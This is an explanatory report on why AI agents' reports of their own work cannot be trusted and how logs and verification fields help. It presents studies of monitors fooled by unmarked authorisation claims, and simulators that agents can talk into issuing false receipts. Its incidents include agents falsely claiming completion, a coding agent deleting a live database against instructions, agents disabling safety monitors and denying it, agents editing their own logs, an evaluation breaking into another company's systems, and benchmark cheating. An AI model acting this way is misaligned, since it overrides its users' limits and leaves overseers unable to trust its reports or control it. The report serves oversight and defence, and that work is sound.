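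Handoffs also use extra tokens when nothing goes wrong. In Banu's illustration, one agent fixes a bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. If three agents share the work, each of the two handoffs takes 25 tokens to write and another 20 for the recipient to work out the missing context. The total rises from 300 to 390 tokens.

Software can turn a worker's claim into an official status without using a language model. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes checking that an agent followed the procedure from checking that its work is correct. Its example orchestrator accepts a programming task as complete if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed its answer at least twice. A later component looks for the text "tests: pass". An agent could satisfy every condition without running a test. The example is schematic,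 so it doesn't show how common this error is.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a human approver doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a manager can properly review 40 claims a day and the agents send her 400. She still signs each one, but has to rely on the orchestrator's summary and green ticks. The log records the same approval whether she read the invoice or only looked at the ticks. Adding more automatic checks may lead her to read fewer invoices.

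They offer no data on when this happens, and it isn't inevitable. The manager could read a random 40 of the 400 invoices carefully and take responsibility for the whole batch. This is close to their proposal to assign responsibility for batches or whole systems. The record should then show which invoices she read, so that nobody thinks she inspected the other 360 before approving them.

### The same claim without the word "unverified"

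Suppose a claims agent writes "UNVERIFIED: the manager approved claim 1047" and the orchestrator shortens this to "the manager approved claim 1047". The recipient no longer knows that someone still has to check the approval. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how much dropping the label affects *monitors*, language models that approve or refuse an action based on such a note.

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate with proper authorisation, such as issuing a $480 refund or approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Each monitor saw every action four times, each time with a different note. One note made no claim about authorisation, and another read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". The other two read only "this action is authorized" and "VERIFIED: this action is authorized". The table gives the approval rates for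 six of the 11 monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No mark | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

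Removing the mark raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama and from 9% to 98% for the largest Qwen model. These monitors treated an unmarked claim almost exactly like a verified one. That is reasonable if the sender marks every unverified claim, but dangerous if another component may have deleted the mark.

Some other monitors ignored the mark. The word "authorized" was apparently enough for Qwen2.5-3B to approve a risky action. It approved only 4% of the risky actions when the note contained no claim, but 99% when the note contained a claim explicitly marked as unverified.

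The unmarked note also drops the phrase "Planner-Agent asserts that", so the experiment doesn't isolate the word "unverified". Hu tested the wording separately and found that "unconfirmed" worked about as well as "unverified", but naming the source did not. In that test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the actions when the note described the authorisation as "requester-reported", compared with 16% when it used "unverified". A handoff that records who made a claim therefore also needs to record whether anyone has checked it.

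Unsupported claims had a smaller effect on requests written by other researchers. Across nine open models, adding a claim of authorisation raised approval from 16% to 30% on harmful requests in WildGuard and from 53% to 74% on unsafe agent actions in ATBench. These comparisons measure the effect of adding the claim, not the effect of losing the mark.

Most of Hu's monitors are small open models, and the risky actions are handwritten. Larger models may do better, but they still make mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, although it is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

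### How summaries and memory lose the mark

Hu also tested whether ordinary components remove the mark when no one is trying to deceive the monitor. Five models summarised notes containing unverified claims, and five compressed such notes for storage in memory. Two strong language models then judged whether the results still conveyed the warning, even without the exact word.

The summarisers lost it completely in 10% to 13% of their outputs. Memory compression lost it much more often, from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one case, the stored note was an instruction to reset the chief executive's password and send out the new one "as per authorization", without the original caveat that nobody had verified the authorisation.

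Hu then connected a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor. The three monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions when the original mark was in place, and 57% to 81% after the note had passed through the summariser and the compressor.

The low initial rates came with refusals of safe requests. With the mark in place, the monitors refused between 47% and 100% of 16 safe requests, and Qwen2.5-14B refused all of them. After the summariser and memory had processed the notes, the monitors refused none. The mark seems to have made the monitors more cautious about everything instead of helping them tell risky actions from safe ones.

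Keeping the wording about verification isn't enough either. When Hu used a better summariser, that wording survived in 98% of the notes, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to say that the action "is authorized and within policy" and add at the end that verification was "not available". A reader could take that to mean that some document was missing, not that the approval itself was in doubt.

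### Telling the checker to be sceptical

One remedy is to instruct the monitor that a claim of authorisation counts only if someone has explicitly verified it. Hu found that this worked for two of the Qwen models, which no longer approved more actions when the "verified" mark was lost. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the instruction made the effect of losing the mark even larger. Llama-3.1-8B became much less willing to approve safe requests, even when their authorisation carried the mark. A company would have to test the instruction on its own monitor, and test it again whenever it changed the model.

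Hu recommends keeping the status in a separate field attached to the claim, which the monitor reads before it approves anything. For claim 1047, the field might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | Manager approved payment of $100 |
| Source | Claims agent |
| Verification status | Unverified |
| Checked by | (empty) |

Ordinary code would copy the field from one component to the next, so the orchestrator's summary couldn't change it. If the field were missing, the code would treat the claim as unverified. Only the component that checks the manager's signature could change the status to "verified". Hu didn't build or test such a system. Some monitors ignored the mark even when it was shown to them directly, so a separate field is likely to help most when code also blocks any payment whose status is "unverified".

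### When a model plays the database

An orchestrator describes a ledger that exists somewhere else, but in some environments for training and testing agents, the ledger exists only in the text that a language model reads and writes. This approach appeals to developers because they can describe a bank, a hospital or a warehouse in words without building the software.

*OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, expresses such a simulator as a function:

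(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f(sₜ, aₜ; c)

Here aₜ is the agent's tool call, oₜ₊₁ is the reply it receives, and c contains the rules, the available tools and the starting state. The state s is not stored separately, so the model has to infer it at each turn from the earlier conversation, with the help of notes such as "remaining_inventory decreases after each booking".

Suppose a simulated company account starts with $5,000 and the agent pays claim 1047, which is for $100. When the agent asks for the balance 20 turns later, the simulator should reply $4,900 minus any later payments. A database would have subtracted each payment when it happened, but a language model acting as the simulator has to find all the payments in the conversation and add them up correctly. If it answers $5,000, there is no other ledger to check the answer against. An agent that checks whether its payment went through would conclude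 that it hadn't, and might pay again.

Keeping an accurate record becomes harder for a language model as changes accumulate. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests the simulator instead of the agent, cites earlier research in which language models predicted the results of programs less accurately as the number of interdependent updates grew. Even if accuracy stayed at 99% per update and errors were independent, a model would get through 50 updates without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

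*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues for environments run by code because anyone can execute an action and inspect the resulting state. This argument is strong when the outcome is a balance or a reservation, but weaker for a conversation with a hotel clerk, because no short program can produce every plausible reply.

Letting one model do several jobs creates a further risk. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes a training system in which the same language model writes the tasks, simulates the interactions and rewards the agent. If that model wrongly treats a payment as complete, it can show the agent a false receipt and then reward the agent for reporting "paid". A separate scorer wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it would still have to rely on the simulated receipt.

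The agent may also be able to influence the simulated record by what it says. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) includes the agent's latest message in the simulator's prompt, along with the conversation history and reference examples. If an agent wrote "as the payment has already gone through, please show the receipt", a simulator might produce a receipt even though no payment was made. A real payment service would check its records and find no payment. If training rewarded the agent for getting the receipt, the agent could learn to claim it had paid instead of paying. Developers can test for this by inserting false statements into the agent's messages and checking whether the simulated state changes.

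*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) relies less on the model's reading of a long conversation. A separate state tracker records only facts that observed actions and replies support, and it can make only a fixed set of change types. When the simulator needs to reproduce something shown earlier, such as a file's contents, it is instructed to retrieve the exact text rather than reconstruct it. This design resembles the event logs that ordinary code uses to keep state, but a language model still makes some of the updates, so an entry can be well formed but wrong.

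τ²-bench avoids much of the problem because its simulated customer can't create a refund by believing in one. A developer training a claims agent could similarly let a model speak for the hotel clerk and keep the bookings and payments in a database.

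## Reports from deployed systems and incidents

The builders of a benchmark or simulator decide in advance what counts as success. In ordinary use, somebody usually has to notice a false report, so evidence from deployed systems depends on who was checking and which records they could read.

### Coding sessions in which the developer objected

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. Developers had published 14,789 of the session logs alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from users of a logging service who had agreed to share them. Some developers used the agent in a code editor and others from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks.

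The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each description and kept 16,118 of 29,896 candidates. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes it kept and judged 93% of them genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,640), the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Even if each of these episodes came from a different session, they would account for no more than 18% of sessions. The true share of sessions with a false report could be higher, because this method can't find false reports that the developer never noticed or fixed without comment.

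In one episode, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts of the task were complete. The developer then tried to use the new feature, which failed because the database lacked a column. The agent's report did not match the state of the environment, and the developer found out immediately because they could run the program themselves.

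Tang and colleagues couldn't determine from the logs what caused about 48% of the inaccurate reports. They also merged each subagent's output into its parent agent's messages, so they can't tell whether a false claim began with a subagent or its parent.

Incomplete logs can make an honest agent look dishonest too. More than a third of the candidates that the second pass rejected were claims that the agent had not done something, when it might have done it outside the logged conversation. Similarly, an auditor who finds no payment call for claim 1047 can't conclude that the payment agent never made one if it could have used an unlogged tool.

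Inaccurate reports made up 27% of episodes on the command line and 20% in code editors. But command-line sessions had far fewer episodes of any kind per turn of conversation. The rate of inaccurate reports therefore works out lower there, at roughly 1.4 per 100 turns compared with 2.7 in editors. The share of inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but total episodes per turn fell, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise in share was also not statistically significant within either setting alone.

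In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. However, the developers were there to step in, which would not be true for a payment agent that runs overnight. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3% and only after an objection in 91%.

### Agents that could edit their own logs

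*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers used and attacked a group of agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, storage and chat access, and the researchers encouraged the agents to set up email accounts. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client and did not reliably check whether the sensitive information was gone.

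The agents stored long-term notes and daily logs in ordinary files. The software described the daily logs as append-only, meaning that an agent should add entries without changing old ones. But nothing enforced this, because the agents could modify any file in their workspace, including these logs and their own operating instructions. In tests, agents able to write to their own logs have sometimes altered them. An investigator therefore needs a log that the agent can't edit, preferably with copies of its hashes held by someone else.

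The study can't provide a failure rate, because the participants were trying to make the agents fail and a single example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Shapira and colleagues also report some attacks that didn't work, including attempted data tampering in which the agent kept to its permitted interface. The agents were less independent than the description may suggest, because people initiated most of their actions and scheduled tasks often failed to start.

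### Three false statements and the records that contradicted them

In three well-known incidents, an agent made a specific false statement that somebody could compare with a record.

| Incident | What the agent stated | Contradicting record | Record holder | When somebody checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | Nobody could restore the deleted data | The backup, which restored it | Replit | When the user tried to restore it anyway |
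| OpenAI monitor, 6 October 2026 | It had not removed an enabled monitor | The code it had changed | OpenAI | By 20 October 2026 |
| Philadelphia police tip, 18 July 2026 | It had seen someone matching a description | The agent's test records | Anthropic | Late September 2026 |

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, reported that Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs apps for users, deleted his app's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent admitted the deletion but told him that he couldn't reverse it. He then tried to restore the database, and it worked. The admission was accurate and useful, but the statement about recovery was wrong and could have led him to give up on data that still existed. Replit responded by separating the agent's development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent's reports are wrong.

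The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked". The same model generated this explanation, and the backup can't confirm or refute it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, says more generally that an agent's account of an incident is a claim rather than evidence. Such an account may still suggest where to look, as the admission did here.

In the second incident, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code at OpenAI. When a user asked whether it had done so, the agent replied, "No [] I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI judged this false. The word "enabled" makes it unclear whether the agent had wrongly concluded that the monitor was switched off or was misdescribing a change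 it had understood.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The same post described a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that had suppressed security alerts three days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that, according to OpenAI, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI couldn't have learned this from the changed code alone, so it presumably relied on a record of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. It didn't class either incident among its most severe.

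In this denial, the agent left out something it had done, which is the reverse of overclaiming. A checker that only looks up each reported action in the log would miss the omission. For claim 1047, such a checker would confirm the $100 payment that the payment agent reported but miss a second $100 payment that the agent didn't mention. The checker also has to search the log for actions missing from the report.

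### A true record of a false tip

The police tip came from a test of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. Law professor Anat Lior writes in PhillyVoice that Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting a form. The model wrote a plausible tip and submitted it, leaving the optional name and contact boxes blank.

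A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, while reviewing its own test records. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October.

The police portal had accurately recorded what it received, but even a signed receipt would have proved only that somebody submitted the tip. The evidence that the tip was false was in Anthropic's records, which indicated that the model had written it as sample content for a practice task. Similarly, if an agent enters a hotel stay that never happened, a claims database can prove only that the entry was made.

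Anthropic's records also helped explain the error. According to Anthropic, they indicated that the model had not written the tip to mislead the police. An investigator who had only the tip would have had little reason to suspect a software test.

### Victims who found out first, and victims who found out late

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to the internet and other companies' systems, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

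The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity internally on 19 July, stopped the evaluations and linked its agents to the attack the next day. Hugging Face therefore detected the break-in from its own records before OpenAI did. But Hugging Face could see only what had happened to its own systems, and OpenAI had to examine its internal records to connect the attack to the evaluation.

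OpenAI then investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and published a technical report. METR, an organisation that measures AI models' capabilities, investigated separately and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This account was fuller than Hugging Face could have produced alone, and outsiders had examined it.

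Another OpenAI agent had accessed private Medicare data through an Australian government website in June 2026. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, 84 days after the breach by Parnes's count. A record of the access is of little use to the people affected unless its holder reads it and tells them.

Both delays are longer than they may look to a developer. During the 84 days before the government heard about the breach, the developer gave it no warning to investigate or to protect the people whose data the agent had accessed. Similarly, if an agent paid claim 1047 into a stranger's account, the company would have a better chance of recovering the $100 that day than three months later.

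### Incidents without a denominator

These cases show that such failures happen outside benchmarks, but not how often. Calculating the rate would require the number of runs in which something similar could have gone wrong, which nobody publishes. In Lior's hypothetical example, agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in every 10,000. That is 100 mistakes a day, enough to fill the news even though the mistake is rare. If the agents carried out only 1,000 tasks a day, the same 100 mistakes would mean that one task in ten went wrong.

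The number of incidents is uncertain too. Parnes compares about 30 disclosed accounts with his own tally of more than 80 incidents. Any tally depends on what counts as an incident, and Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject because he is a co-founder of a security company. A single report may also cover many events. Anthropic's October report described several categories of unintended action, and the US State Department said that an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

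How incidents are discovered also affects which ones people hear about. Suppose agents cause 100 failures that damage other companies and 100 that affect only their own developer. If the victims find and publish 60 of the first group and the developer publishes five of the second, readers will see 12 times as many failures that damaged other companies as internal ones. False reports of success may be especially hard to find, because people have a reason to stop looking once a record is marked "paid".

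Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would also make those that review their logs thoroughly and publish the results look worse than those that do neither. Anthropic found the police tip by reviewing its own records. A company that had deleted those records or never reviewed them might have reported no incident.

Many of the known cases also come from evaluations and internal tests, where agents may have unusual tasks or weaker safeguards. OpenAI's models, for example, had reduced safeguards during the Hugging Face incident. But Anthropic notes that several of the incidents in its report happened during ordinary use of Claude Haiku 4.5.

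### One set of runs, three scores

Cheating also affects the figures that developers and researchers use to judge a model. METR concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. More commonly, an agent cheats within a test by passing it in a way the rules don't allow.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

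A small example shows how the counting rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. The success rate for these tasks is:

- 4/10, or 40%, if cheating counts as failure.
- 4/7, or 57%, if the testers leave out the runs with cheating.
- 7/10, or 70%, if cheating counts as success.

Twenty-hour tasks therefore exceed the model's time horizon under the strict rule but not under the other two. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are better evidence of how much the score depends on the rule than of what the model can do.

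To correct a final score for cheating, someone needs the log of each run, a verdict on whether the model followed the rules, and the counting rule. Similarly, suppose a company scores its payment agent by the share of claims it closes. If the agent closed some claims without paying them, the company has to compare each closure with the ledger to calculate an accurate score.

### Who has to keep logs under the EU's AI Act

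The European Union's AI Act requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work.

| Article | Who is responsible | Duty |
|---|---|---|
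| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Providers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They may need to keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

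These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

An agent that only processes expense claims is probably not high-risk. It might be if the company also used it to evaluate employees' behaviour, because the Act's list includes systems that do this. The agent's supplier and the company would then each have to keep the logs on their own servers. If the company received only the payment agent's messages, its logs would contain little more than self-reports. None of the three articles requires an independent party to hold a copy, so a company that wants this has to ask for it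 in the contract.

### What the US practices say about records

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that this is the Trump administration's name for AI.

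The practices concern *control incidents*, in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised financial transactions among the document's examples. A payment agent that paid an unapproved claim would therefore probably count, but one that reported "paid" without paying might not, because the false message alone may not breach a security measure. A company that recorded only control incidents could miss many false reports of success.

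The definition also excludes actions that an attacker instructed the agent to take. If the payment agent sent $100 to a stranger, investigators would need to know whether a hidden instruction in the invoice had caused it. The log therefore has to include what the agent read as well as what it did.

According to National Law Review, the recommended practices include keeping time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs with enough detail to reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning. Agents shouldn't be able to access or interfere with the logs or the monitoring. Organisations should also log rejected actions and tool calls. In Zhu and colleagues' trials, these records were the only sign that some models had requested actions with invalid proofs.

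The practices advise that humans verify the key facts of an incident and that models from a different family than the original model cross-check them. A checker from the same family might share the agent's errors. The practices also advise organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them. A future victim in Australia's position could then see the developer's record of the incident.

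Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that the August 2026 guidance for federal agencies treats AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events. A model can help an investigator find the log entry for claim 1047, but its summary shouldn't replace that entry. The guidance also warns that logs can be useless in an investigation if they arrive late, have unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries.

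Complete logs may contain personal data that the organisation would otherwise delete. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their logging practices with their privacy and retention rules before an incident. NIST, the standards agency, plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and is considering changes to its guidance on log management.

How long to keep logs depends partly on how long people take to discover incidents. The baseline for federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year in which they can still retrieve older ones. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, so deleting test records after 60 days would have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it.
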